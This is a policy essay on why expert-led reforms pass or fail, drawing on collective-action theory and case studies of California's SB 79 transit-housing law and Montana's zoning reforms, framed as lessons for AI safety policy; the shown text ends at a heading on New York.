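# How expert-led reform movements won or lost, and what AI safety policy can learn from them

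## Expert agreement, coalitions and durable law

Expert-led reform is a change in law or treaty that specialists work out and argue for before most voters or political parties take an interest. Economists wanted cities to allow more homes near railway stations, medical researchers wanted companies to publish their drug trial results, and physicists wanted a ban on nuclear tests, all years before a legislature or treaty conference acted. Some of these campaigns produced rules that governments still enforce. Others produced a statute that agencies neglected, a treaty that nobody could verify, or no law or treaty at all.

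Specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) are at an early stage of the same process. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records wide agreement among researchers on what safety research should cover, though its contributors differ on what should come first. Some governments have begun to write rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The older campaigns show what can happen between expert agreement and a lasting law, and a small body of theory from economics and political science helps explain why so many of them stalled.

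### Concentrated costs and scattered benefits

A reform can be good for a country and still have almost nobody working for it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A law that benefits a group benefits even the members who did nothing to bring it about, so a self-interested member has reason to leave the work to others. Olson gave an example in *collective action* (2008), an encyclopedia entry that restates the theory. In a group of ten identical members, one who acts alone for the common interest receives a tenth of the benefit, and in a group of a million, a millionth. But two big firms that want the same subsidy each get a large share of whatever their lobbying wins, and each feels the effect if the other stops, so they have reason to bargain until both contribute.

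Olson's examples of groups that do not organise were consumers, taxpayers, the poor and the unemployed. Large groups can overcome the problem, but mostly through what he called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual contributes. A trade union can make membership a condition of the job, and a medical association can offer its members journals, referrals and insurance. Skilled professionals can use these incentives more easily than poorer workers can. In expert-led reform, the specialists and the firms that would bear the cost can therefore usually organise, while the people the reform would help mostly do not.

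Taken literally, the theory is too strong. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, noted that it acquired the name "zero contribution thesis", but many people do contribute. James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, had already made that objection in *Political Organizations* (1973). According to Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson*, he argued that people also join groups for company and status, and for the satisfaction of serving a goal they think important. These motives explain why reform groups exist, but they do not give those groups the budget of a trade association.

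The last chapter of Wilson's book describes four kinds of politics, depending on whether a policy's costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many. The examples below come from a Stanford web page, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: organised sides fight each other (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics: organised losers face unorganised winners (closing loopholes) |
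| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: organised winners meet little resistance (rivers and harbours projects) | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise (welfare increases) |

Expert-led reforms often fall in Wilson's entrepreneurial cell, named for the legislator, official or campaigner who takes up the cause of people who have not organised. Wilson did not think such causes were hopeless, and Contemporary Thinkers describes entrepreneurial politics as a surprisingly strong force in America between 1966 and 1994, the period of the major environmental and consumer-safety laws.

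Housing shows how the scheme works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city allows only detached houses on the streets around a railway station, and a bill would permit blocks of flats there. Two hundred homeowners live on those streets, and each expects their house to lose $10,000 in value, a total of $2 million. The bill would lead to a thousand new flats, which would lower rents across the metropolitan area by $2 a month for a million renting households, a total of $24 million a year. The gain is twelve times the loss in the first year alone. But each renting household would gain only $24 a year, hardly enough to justify an evening at a planning hearing, and most renters have never heard of the bill. Each owner has $10,000 at stake, knows the neighbours and votes in the city, while many of the renters vote elsewhere. The owners therefore fill the hearing, and the bill fails.

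Gustavsson (1980) pointed out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson's categories apply to a change in policy. Whoever drafts the change can therefore move it from one category to another. If the housing bill requires union wages on the new building sites, construction workers gain a concentrated benefit, and an organised group now wants the bill to pass. If it exempts the streets whose owners have hired a lawyer, the opposition shrinks. Such an exemption is a side payment, a concession to a blocking interest in return for its support or neutrality. A blocking interest is an organised group that can stop the measure at some stage. These stages (a committee, a floor vote, a governor's signature, a court) are veto points, and each extra one gives a blocking interest another chance to ask for a concession.

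### Expert networks, advocacy coalitions and policy windows

Governments sometimes need specialists to help them understand a problem, an advantage that homeowners and trade associations lack. In his *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and practices for dealing with the problem. In one of the cases in the special issue, the scientists who warned about the ozone layer agreed that certain industrial gases were destroying it, that governments ought to prevent the harm, and that controls on those gases would do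 so.

In Haas's account, ministers who do not understand how a physical or social process works cannot tell what their country's interest is. They ask people who do understand it, and the answer shapes what the government wants. If members of the network then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence outlasts the first request for advice.

Power still limits what experts can achieve. One contributor to the issue, John Ikenberry, studied the economists behind the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War, and Haas concluded from this study that experts could agree only in areas away from the political fight. He also accepted that expert networks have more influence on the form of a policy than on whether states follow the networks' preferences, which depends heavily on the distribution of power. The members of such a network don't all have to agree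 with each other. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American arms control community was several factions with common rivals.

An epistemic community can advise on policy but seldom has the votes to pass a law. The political scientist Paul Sabatier, working with Hank Jenkins-Smith from the late 1980s, developed a theory of the wider alliances that experts join. He used "advocacy coalition" to mean legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists who share basic beliefs about a policy area and coordinate their work over a decade or more. Members will compromise on details such as a budget or a deadline but rarely change their deeper beliefs about what government is for, so new evidence tends to move opponents less than the experts expect. Large changes more often follow an outside shock, such as an election or an economic crisis. The word "coalition"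 on its own has a looser meaning and covers groups that work for the same law, whatever their reasons. A building union and an environmental charity, for example, can back the same housing bill and disagree about nearly everything else.

John Kingdon, another American political scientist, wrote about timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three mostly separate streams: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists refine among themselves, and politics, including elections, the public mood and organised pressure. When the three meet, often after a disaster or a change of government, a policy window opens, which may close within months. Specialists control only the proposals, but they can have a draft bill ready when a crisis comes. Windows can also open before an industry has settled into its habits. *The California Report on Frontier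 AI Policy* (2025) compared consumer products, energy and the early internet, and concluded that early windows are important for building flexible and robust rules.

A law passed in haste can fail to help the people it was written for. Congress created Hope for Homeowners in the summer of 2008, during the American mortgage crisis, so that people at risk of foreclosure could refinance into insured fixed-rate loans. Kamarck reported in *Reinventing Reform* that by December the programme had drawn 312 applicants and refinanced 25 mortgages, when more than 400,000 people owed more than their houses were worth. Lenders disliked the terms, and borrowers faced too many hurdles.

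### After the law passes

Kamarck, who had run the Clinton administration's government-reform programme, told that story in a review of the main study of what happens to reforms after they become law. That study, Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008), followed American reforms in fields including taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and pollution, and found that later politicians quietly reversed or weakened several that had at first been highly praised. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed special tax breaks to pay for lower rates, but by 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which hindered or undid the reform. A 1996 law cut back farm subsidies, but substantial subsidies had returned by 2002. Congress repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 almost immediately, after wealthier pensioners objected to paying for cover they already had.

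Other reforms lasted. Airline deregulation did, in Patashnik's analysis, because it destroyed the arrangement between regulators and airlines that the old system rested on. The trading scheme for the pollution that causes acid rain outlived the coalition that passed it because the bargain behind it held. He calls the general mechanism positive policy feedback. A durable law gives firms or citizens a stake in keeping it, encourages them to make investments that are hard to reverse, and divides or weakens its opponents. Side payments can also help, since a group that received something for its consent has less reason to fight the law later, but too many of them overwhelm the reform. In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Patashnik said that organised supporters matter more in the long run than favourable polls when a law passes.

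He also cited a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, which estimated that a federal programme in its first ten years has a four to five per cent chance each year of ending or changing substantially, and about a one per cent chance each year of being terminated outright. The risk falls after a decade. Patashnik and Zelizer explained in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that opponents can also undermine a programme without openly repealing it, by starving it of money or passing a new law that makes the old one ineffective. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) complained that policy analysts usually ask whether a measure can pass and rarely whether it will last.

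Feedback is hard to produce on purpose. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 directed clean-energy subsidies to every part of the United States, with much of the money in Republican and swing states, partly to build support in both parties. DeSmith, in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*, described three surveys of more than 5,000 people in all that tested in 2024 whether this had worked. People who lived near a new project were more likely to know about it but no more likely to credit President Biden. Overall, 49 per cent gave at least some of the credit to their governor and 41 per cent to Biden. Congress repealed part of the law in 2025 on a party-line vote.

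The strongest evidence that policy wins can last comes from state referendums. In *How long do policy changes matter* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff compared measures that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed in more than 800 close votes since 1900. Chance largely decides such close votes, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. A hundred years later, just under 80 per cent of the measures that passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that failed. He found no sign that the policies had created their own support. People had stopped thinking about them, and measures that had drawn more press coverage before the vote lasted less well.

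The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in place if some version of it remained, which can miss slow erosion like that of the 1986 tax law. His measures also came mostly from popular votes in the states, whereas Patashnik chose broad reforms that took something away from organised groups. They do disagree about why laws last. Supporters should keep quiet after they win if inattention protects a law, but should recruit a constituency as fast as they can if that is what protects it. Patashnik's advice to recruit a constituency looks safer where organised losers remain in business and keep employing lobbyists, because those opponents will not forget the law.

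### Five questions for each case

Since passage says so little by itself, five questions serve as the test for each campaign.

1. **Was a rule enacted?** A report, a declaration or a company's voluntary pledge does not count.
2. **Was it binding?** The text has to place a duty on somebody and attach a consequence to breaking it.
3. **Was it enforced?** The evidence lies in inspections, fines, refused permits and court orders. For a treaty, much depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the rule.
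4. **Did it survive** a change of government, a lawsuit or its own expiry date? Some laws and funding powers lapse unless the legislature renews them, a step called reauthorisation. A higher level of government may also override the rule, which lawyers call preemption.
5. **Did it change what happened in the world?** That could mean more homes built, more trial results published or fewer weapons tested.

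A durable law is a binding rule that officials enforce and that survives such a trial. The last requirement is separate from durability, because a law can survive for decades because it demands nothing of anyone. Hope for Homeowners met the first requirement but failed the fifth. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act was binding but failed the fourth. The 1986 tax reform partly met the fourth, since Congress never repealed it as a whole but undid much of it.

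### Limits of the comparison

These ten cases, nine from older fields and one from AI, cannot yield a success rate. They are all well known, and well-known cases usually ended in a striking victory or failure, so the many proposals that died unnoticed are missing. Patashnik likewise argued that people believe government programmes live for ever because they remember the survivors. The literature behind the theories has a similar bias. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most research on epistemic communities looks only at scientists and relies on single cases.

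Most of the cases are also American. The United States has two legislative chambers, a presidential veto, strong courts and fifty state governments, so a bill can be blocked at more points there than in a country where one party controls parliament. Those same veto points make a law harder to repeal once it passes. Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies* (2025) argues that a party newly in power finds its rivals' laws surprisingly difficult to repeal. In London or Brussels, a law may be easier to pass and harder to keep, or the reverse.

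Reform outcomes have several causes, and statistical studies have not settled how much each one matters. One large study that Patashnik and Zelizer cite found that laws passed when a single party controlled Congress and the presidency were more likely to keep their original form. Another, by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, found that laws passed with votes from only one party were more likely to face repeal. Both findings may be right, since amendment and repeal are different events, but neither gives reformers a simple rule. A law on the books also does not prove that the campaign for it made the difference, because nearly two in five of the narrowly defeated measures in the referendum data were in force a century later anyway.

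A close reading of cases can trace who objected, at which veto point, and what changed their position. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, defended studying only three extreme repeal fights on the ground that features common to all three can suggest explanations worth testing elsewhere. Such explanations are hard to test on AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, rely mainly on nuclear arms control while admitting that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI, and AI can change during negotiations.

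## Housing near transit in California, 2018 to 2026

Between 2018 and 2025 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who also wrote California's main AI safety bills, proposed three versions of a law to let developers build apartments near frequent public transport even where city zoning forbade them. The first, Senate Bill (SB) 827, died in its first committee. SB 50 fell three votes short in the state Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 79 on 10 October 2025. The economic argument hardly changed in those years, but the later bills had more organised supporters and exempted more places and buildings.

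### What economists agree on and voters doubt

Most economists who study housing accept that building more homes slows rent growth across a region. Part of the effect comes through a chain of moves. When a household moves into an expensive new apartment, someone else moves into the older home it left, and a few moves later a cheaper home becomes available.

Economists have argued more about how a new building affects rents nearby, since an expensive one might attract richer tenants and push rents up. Brian Asquith, Evan Mast and Davin Reed tested this in *Local Effects of Large New Apartment Buildings in Low-Income Areas* (2023). They compared rents close to new buildings with rents slightly farther away, and with rents near sites where developers built later. Rents near the new buildings were about 6 per cent lower, and more people moved in from low-income areas. Because developers choose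 where to build, streets that got a building a few years later are a fairer comparison than streets where no developer wanted to build.

That study measured single buildings, whereas Wiener's bills would change the rules for whole districts. The closest test of such a change comes from Auckland, New Zealand, which in 2016 allowed denser building on about three-quarters of its residential land. The economist Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy estimated in 2023 that, six years later, rents for three-bedroom homes were 26 to 33 per cent lower than in a weighted average of other New Zealand towns. The size of that estimate depends on how well smaller towns can stand in for the country's largest city.

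Many voters do not share the economists' view. Christopher Elmendorf, Clayton Nall and Stan Oklobdzija surveyed residents of American cities and suburbs three times for *The Folk Economics of Housing* (2025), and only a minority expected a large increase in a region's housing to lower prices or rents. In an earlier paper by the same team, 30 to 40 per cent expected a 10 per cent increase to do so, although respondents generally gave the textbook answer about supply in other markets. Their beliefs about housing were weak and unstable, but they blamed developers and landlords more consistently, and large majorities in both parties supported price controls.

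Olson's theory explains why renters who would gain from new building do not organise. The surveys also show that many of them do not expect to gain at all. The earlier paper found that renters who doubted the effect of supply were less willing to let a state override local zoning. Reformers therefore could not count on even silent support from most renters, the largest group of beneficiaries.

The people who did believe the economists began to organise in the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s. They called themselves YIMBYs ("yes in my back yard"), in response to the older label NIMBY ("not in my back yard") for residents who oppose building near them. California YIMBY's *Historic Housing Legislation Passes in California* traces the transit bills to a San Francisco bar in 2017, where Brian Hanlon, now the group's chief executive, pitched the idea to his co-founders. In *Maybe California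 Deserves Nice Things*, an activist who writes as jeremyl put the cost of the following decade of organising at tens of millions of dollars, much of it for professional organisers. He compared the final vote to a win for a favourite sports team, which fits Wilson's view that people also join causes for company and conviction, though this movement had paid staff too.

### Two defeats

Levin (2018) reported in *The State's Most Controversial Housing Bill in Years Just Died* that SB 827 would have let developers put up five-storey buildings near major transit stops, including in neighbourhoods of detached houses. Wiener tried early on to answer tenants' fears by amending the bill in February. *Senate Bill 827* (California State Senate, 2018) summarises the amendments, which would have applied local requirements for affordable homes to the new buildings and banned the demolition of rent-controlled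 homes unless the city passed a resolution to consider such demolitions.

On 17 April 2018 the bill got 4 of the 7 ayes it needed in a 13-member Senate committee, with 6 noes and 3 members not voting (LegiScan, *Votes*). *Four Interest Groups Contributed to the California Transit-Housing Bill's Defeat* (Dawid, 2018) notes that only two of the ayes came from Democrats, the party that ran the state. Dawid was also struck by how many opponents were groups one would expect to want more housing.

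SB 50 failed on the Senate floor. LegiScan's *CA SB50* lists two floor votes, on 29 and 30 January 2020, each with 18 ayes, 15 noes and 6 members not voting. A bill needs 21 ayes in the 40-seat Senate, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. California YIMBY's press release also reports that the bill failed on the floor, but the group's communications director wrote in an email, which jeremyl quotes, that time ran out before the Senate could vote.

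Before that, the bill had been delayed for most of a year. In April 2019 it cleared two committees by 9 to 1 and 6 to 1, but in May the Appropriations Committee held it back. That committee formally reviews what bills will cost the state, but it can also stall a bill without any member having to vote against it. In January 2020 senators voted 29 to 10 to bring the bill out of committee, but two days later only 18 voted to pass it.

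The League of California Cities (2020), in a letter to the Appropriations chair, continued to oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. The cities objected to losing control over planning. Opposition also came from Holly Mitchell, a Los Angeles Democrat, who on the floor called gentrification "a core fear", as California Globe reported. She was concerned that richer newcomers might push out residents, so a single amendment could hardly satisfy both her and the cities.

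### Smaller laws that passed

Meanwhile the legislature passed narrower housing laws. The *SB-330 Housing Crisis Act of 2019*, which Newsom signed that October, restricted how cities could block housing. Other laws made it easier for owners to build accessory dwelling units, which are small backyard homes, and California YIMBY credits those laws with a wave of construction. Later laws allowed duplexes and small apartment buildings in more places and strengthened the Housing Accountability Act, which limits a city's power to refuse a project that meets the city's own rules. In 2022 AB 2097 ended parking requirements within half a mile of transit.

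The largest of these changes came in 2025, a few months before SB 79. The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 requires public agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they approve, and opponents of housing had long sued over those studies to delay projects. The legislature exempted most new housing on vacant or underused urban land from the act, and also exempted advanced manufacturing plants. According to Fulton's *Legislative Roundup* (2026), legislators voted the next year to roll back the manufacturing exemption, but Newsom vetoed the bill.

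California YIMBY argues that these laws made SB 79 easier to pass. SB 827 and SB 50 had each bundled several reforms, but the legislature then enacted the other pieces separately, so SB 79 could deal only with building near stations. The group sponsored many of these laws and has an interest in crediting them, but its reasoning is sound. Each piece has fewer opponents than the whole, and a city that has already lost its parking rules has one less reason to oppose the next bill.

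### How SB 79 got through

SB 79 allows apartment buildings on residential, mixed-use and commercial sites near a qualifying transit stop, according to the Association of Bay Area Governments' guide *Senate Bill 79 (2025)*. Sites must be within half a mile of the stop in larger cities and a quarter of a mile in small ones. The state's height limits range from 55 to 95 feet, depending on how close the site is to the stop and how good the service is, according to *California Legislature Passes New Bill to Encourage More Homes Near Transit*, a summary by the law firm Coblentz.

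LegiScan's *CA SB79* records nine votes in 2025 at which the bill could have died. The last column gives the number of votes the bill needed each time, which was a majority of all members, present or not.

| Veto point | Date | Ayes–noes | Ayes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Housing Committee | 22 April | 6–2 | 6 |
| Senate Local Government Committee | 30 April | 4–3 | 4 |
| Senate Appropriations Committee | 23 May | 4–2 | 4 |
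| Senate floor | 3 June | 21–13 | 21 |
| Assembly Housing Committee | 2 July | 9–2 | 7 |
| Assembly Local Government Committee | 16 July | 6–1 | 6 |
| Assembly Appropriations Committee | 29 August | 8–6 | 8 |
| Assembly floor | 11 September | 43–19 | 41 |
| Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 12 September | 21–8 | 21 |

In seven of nine votes, the bill received exactly as many yes votes as it needed. These margins slightly overstate the risk of defeat, since members who dislike a difficult vote sometimes abstain once a bill has enough support. But if the bill had lost one supporter in any of those seven votes, it would have failed unless another member stepped in.

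The first two committees approved the bill without the support of their chairs. Members rarely defy a chair, who can retaliate by blocking their bills, and jeremyl found no other bill that session that had passed two committees in a row without their chairs' support. The 8 to 6 vote in Assembly Appropriations came after a substitute had taken one member's seat.

Between these votes the bill went through 13 rounds of amendment, with more than 100 separate changes by jeremyl's count. Some removed whole counties. SB 79 applies only in the eight counties with at least 15 high-frequency stops, which leaves out wealthy Marin County and neighbouring Contra Costa. Several cities in Contra Costa had lobbied hard against the bill and swayed key legislators. They dropped their opposition once the bill excluded the county, and the bill regained votes.

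Other changes addressed tenant groups' concerns. According to jeremyl, developers cannot use SB 79 to replace a building of more than two homes, so most of the land it opens up holds shops or single houses. The original bill required 5 per cent of a project's homes to be affordable to very low-income households or 10 per cent to low-income ones, and Wiener raised these shares to 7 and 13 per cent. Many tenant organisations then moved from opposition to neutrality.

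The final Senate vote had three more ayes and seven fewer noes than the vote on SB 50, and 11 senators did not vote. Concessions seem to have worked partly by reducing opposition. Interest groups that became neutral helped the bill because they no longer gave wavering members a reason to vote no, though senators who abstained did not help it.

### The labour deal

Construction unions were among the strongest lobbies reformers dealt with in the state capital. California YIMBY's *YIMBYs Craft Labor Deal for SB 79* describes the deal the group negotiated with them. Developers of any building over 85 feet must use workers from participating construction unions, unless the project attracts fewer than three qualified bids. On land owned by a transit agency, the developer must either follow the same rule or sign a project labour agreement, a contract with the unions that covers the whole site. SB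 79 does not authorise new hotels.

In return, UNITE HERE, which represents hotel and restaurant workers, supported the bill. The State Building and Construction Trades, an alliance of unions, dropped its opposition and became neutral. The carpenters' union also backed the bill, according to jeremyl.

The 85-foot threshold kept this side payment cheap. SB 79's own height limits stop at 95 feet, so only the tallest buildings cross the threshold, and these most need specialised crews. The law's mid-rise buildings, which have less room in their budgets, are exempt from the requirement. As with any threshold, developers can stay just below it. If they stop at 84 feet, the unions will have gained little and the state will lose the homes on the upper floors.

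### Objections from tenants and cities

Tenant advocates mainly feared that developers would demolish cheap older flats. The limit on replacing existing buildings addresses that fear, but small apartment blocks often stand on the land near stations where taller ones would make sense, so the limit also makes it harder to build there. One reader of jeremyl's essay asked whether legislators had considered a compromise that would let developers demolish such a block after offering its tenants equivalent homes in the new one at their old rent.

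Fear of gentrification is harder to settle. The finding that large new buildings lower rents nearby is evidence against it, but that finding is an average and would be no comfort to a household that had to leave. Tenant groups still wanted more affordable homes than they got, and earlier state laws had required developers to make at least 20 per cent of homes affordable in exchange for faster approval. Critics reply that such quotas work like a tax on building. If a higher quota makes a project unprofitable, the developer builds no homes, affordable or otherwise.

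The strongest complaint is that a building that opens in 2031 does not help a renter who faces a rent increase next year. Increasing supply does not solve this problem, and some economists who favour more building also favour rent subsidies in the meantime. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers state politics, judged that the 2025 legislative session had offered existing renters little, and that high interest rates, tariffs and labour costs would hold back building even under the new rules.

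Cities argued for local planning. Oliver Chi, Santa Monica's city manager, defended his council's decision to postpone SB 79 as a way to plan for growth "on our own local terms" (Chi (2026), in *CA Approves City's SB79 Ordinance, Confirming Delay Until 2030*, a reprint of his newsletter). The usual reply is that each city's refusal burdens people who live elsewhere and cannot vote there. SB 79 does let a city adopt an alternative plan that moves the required homes around, provided that every plot keeps between half and twice the density set by the state law. SB 79 also did not amend the environmental review law or give projects automatic approval, so a city can still review them unless another statute prevents it.

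### What the exemptions cost

SB 79 took effect on 1 July 2026. By June many cities were already relying heavily on its temporary exclusions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). *Cities Tussle With HCD Over SB 79 Implementation* (Fulton, 2026) lists the land a city may exclude until about a year after its next housing plan: sites already zoned for at least half the density the law sets, certain poorer areas, zones at high risk of fire, historic properties and land exposed to rising seas. Cities can permanently exclude industrial employment hubs and sites at least a mile's walk from the station.

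Santa Monica shows how far a city can legally take such delays. In November 2026 the state housing department let the city exclude six of its seven transit zones until 2030. Too few plots around the seventh station met the state's test, so in September the council had allowed more building on 89 single-house plots to qualify for the delay there too. The exemption led to a little rezoning but postponed much more than it caused.

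Palo Alto gives some idea of how much housing the delays hold back. The city's own limits took effect on 16 July, 15 days after SB 79. In those 15 days it received nine preliminary applications for 341 homes, according to the City of Palo Alto's *Status of the City's Temporary SB 79 Implementation Regulations*. The 2019 Housing Crisis Act, one of the smaller laws, made SB 79 more effective by letting developers lock in its more generous rules with a preliminary application, if they filed a full application within 180 days.

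California YIMBY, which is tracking the projects, wrote after the law's first month that most cities appeared to be applying it in good faith. By the end of July it had counted 15 proposed projects in five cities, with at least several hundred homes in total. If that count includes all of Palo Alto's projects, more than half of the projects in the state came from that city's two-week gap.

### Enforcement

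The state housing department has been strict with cities, and by early November 2026 it had found Beverly Hills, Burlingame, Pasadena and Oceanside out of compliance, as Fulton reported. The most contentious dispute concerns the density bonus, an older state law that lets a developer who includes affordable homes exceed the local limit, often by 50 to 100 per cent. San Francisco, Beverly Hills and Burlingame argued that developers should not be able to add this bonus on top of SB 79 under the cities' alternative plans, but the department disagreed. The outcome will affect what gets built. *Santa Monica Approves Second SB 79 Housing Development* (Hall, 2026) reports that a developer in Santa Monica has proposed a 12-storey building with 32 homes under SB 79, and a building that tall presumably depends on the bonus.

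Private groups are suing too. *Three California cities sued over transit housing law defiance* (Once, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Californians for Homeownership sued San Diego, San Francisco and Montebello in August. The nonprofit accuses San Diego of excluding sites near trolley stations because of small gaps in the pavement, and San Francisco of misusing the label "industrial employment hub". Montebello banned SB 79 projects in June, which the plaintiff says breaks the Housing Crisis Act. The state's association of estate agents sponsors the nonprofit, which had already brought enforcement actions against ten other cities. Estate agents earn money when homes are sold, so the law has an organised group with a commercial reason to defend it, much as Patashnik recommends.

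The state also enforces an older law requiring each city to adopt a plan showing where new homes can go. In July 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued five cities that had not adopted adequate plans (CBS News' *California sues Turlock, 4 other cities* (2026)). The penalties for defying SB 79 increase on 1 January 2027. From then, a city that rejects a qualifying project in an area with good schools and jobs will be presumed to have broken the Housing Accountability Act and will be liable for fines, according to Cox Castle's *Governor Signs SB 79*, another law firm's guide. Newsom leaves office a few days later, so his successor will decide how strictly to enforce these laws.

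As of late 2026, SB 79 is binding, and officials and courts have begun to test it, but nobody yet knows whether it has added homes. The governor's office reports that annual residential construction has risen 59 per cent since 2018 (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs housing legislation* (2026)). It published that figure less than three months after SB 79 took effect, so the law did not cause the rise. Backyard homes and the other early reforms may explain some of it, but a before-and-after figure cannot separate their effects from those of interest rates or demand.

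### The 2026 session

Housing bills had become much easier to pass by the next session. AB 2074 forbids seven large cities from capping apartment buildings below 150 feet in new districts around transit hubs, according to Kushner (2026), *More high-rises could be coming to 7 California cities*, written before the governor signed the bill. The Assembly passed it 55 to 5 in May (Malone Méndez, 2026, *Skyscrapers encouraged*). SB 79 had drawn 19 noes there eight months earlier. AB 2074 allows taller buildings than SB 79 but covers far fewer places, so most legislators could vote for it without changing anything in their own districts.

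On 29 September Newsom announced that he had approved AB 2074, along with laws that speed up approval for townhouses, simplify rules for factory-built homes and limit repeated reviews of building permits. Under SB 1014 a city must tell a builder about all its infrastructure fees within 30 days of a permit application (California YIMBY, *Governor Newsom Signs Bill to Make Local Housing Fees Transparent*, 2026). In November voters approved Proposition 1, which lets the state borrow $11.25 billion for affordable housing (Jaynes, *Big wins, big failures, big hopes on housing heading toward 2027*, 2026). A year earlier the legislature had not taken up a housing bond.

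The notable failure was AB 1157, a tenants' bill that would have tightened limits on rent increases. It died early in 2026 in the Assembly Judiciary Committee for the second year running (Construction Owners' *California Democrats push housing bonds as rent control bill fails again*), even though its author, Ash Kalra, chaired the committee. Landlords and the building industry strongly opposed it, according to Woo (2026), a housing policy researcher. The legislature thus adopted the remedy that economists prefer and most survey respondents doubt, but rejected the kind that large majorities of respondents say they want. Californians' own votes show less clear support for rent control than the national surveys do. In 2018, 2020 and 2024 they rejected ballot measures to let cities widen rent control, each time after landlords had spent heavily against the measures.

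## Zoning reform in other states and in Congress

In California, Wiener relied on Democratic votes, trade unions and a professional activist movement. Montana's Republican-led legislature overrode local zoning with a different coalition, and did most of the work in its 2023 session. The state's population had grown by 10 per cent between 2010 and 2020 and its housing stock by only 7 per cent. Average home prices then rose 36 per cent in three years, according to Planning Magazine's *Did the Montana Miracle Answer the State's Housing Prayers?*

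### Montana's task force and its four laws

In July 2022 Montana's Republican governor, Greg Gianforte, set up a 26-member housing task force of legislators from both parties, officials, developers, estate agents, bankers, planners, researchers and activists. The group wrote three reports listing causes of the housing shortage and possible remedies, according to *Governor Gianforte Praises Montana Supreme Court Ruling Upholding Pro-Housing Reforms*, from the Montana Governor's Office. The legislature meets only every second year, so it mattered that the group started before the 2023 session.

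Kendall Cotton, a member who runs the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank, told Planning Magazine that the group's main argument was that restricting density in cities pushes builders into the surrounding countryside. Environmentalists on the left could support denser cities to protect nature, free-market advocates to defend property rights, and rural conservatives to save farming communities. State Senator Forrest Mandeville, who is also a planner, recalled that estate agents, environmental groups and local-government groups were all on the same side.

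The legislature passed the package almost unanimously. The requirements in the table come from the Montana Supreme Court's *Montanans Against Irresponsible Densification, LLC v. State of Montana* (2026).

| Law | What cities must do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 528 | Allow at least one accessory dwelling unit on any plot with a detached house | All municipalities |
| SB 323 | Allow duplexes wherever they allow detached houses | Cities of at least 5,000 people |
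| SB 245 | Allow apartments and mixed-use buildings in commercial zones, under certain conditions | Urban municipalities of at least 5,000 |
| SB 382 | Plan ahead for growth with wide public comment, then let staff approve projects that fit the plan | Municipalities of at least 5,000 in counties of at least 70,000 |

Montana's planning act, SB 382, may explain why the cities did not fight the state's zoning reforms. Kelly Lynch, who used to run the Montana League of Cities and Towns, complained that legislators had kept patching the planning statutes to help particular developers and had made the statutes worse each time. The new act replaced those patches with one system, and councils no longer had to hold a hearing on every building. The Montana League went to court to defend the state's laws, whereas the League of California Cities had opposed SB 50.

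Montanans Against Irresponsible Densification (MAID), a group of about a dozen homeowners, sued in December 2023, and before the end of the month a judge had blocked the laws on duplexes and accessory units. The state Supreme Court reversed that order eight months later. In March 2025 the trial judge rejected MAID's claim that the laws treated some homeowners unfairly, but struck down the planning act's limits on public comment about individual projects.

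On 17 March 2026 Montana's Supreme Court upheld those limits too. The state constitution promises citizens a reasonable opportunity to take part before an agency makes its final decision, but the court held that the legislature may design that opportunity. Extensive comment while a city writes its plan, with a right of appeal later, was enough for the court to uphold the act. Because MAID challenged the act as a whole, it had to show that the act could never operate lawfully. That test is hard to meet, and a neighbour challenging one particular approval might do better.

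The legislature had meanwhile passed a second package in 2025 that legalised accessory units in the rest of the state, allowed buildings of up to six storeys despite local height limits, and cut parking requirements for most apartment buildings. Another 2025 law, SB 121, restored public notice and a 15-day comment period for individual projects, a concession to MAID's side. Most of its changes expire on 30 June 2027, and the stricter 2023 rules will then return unless legislators act in the 2027 session.

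Few homes can be credited to the reform so far. Cities did not have to follow the planning act until May 2026, and Bozeman, the state's fourth-largest city, already allowed much of what the laws require. In Whitefish, a fast-growing resort town, a local housing advocate attributes two projects to the reform, with 40 and about 210 homes.

### New York's binding targets

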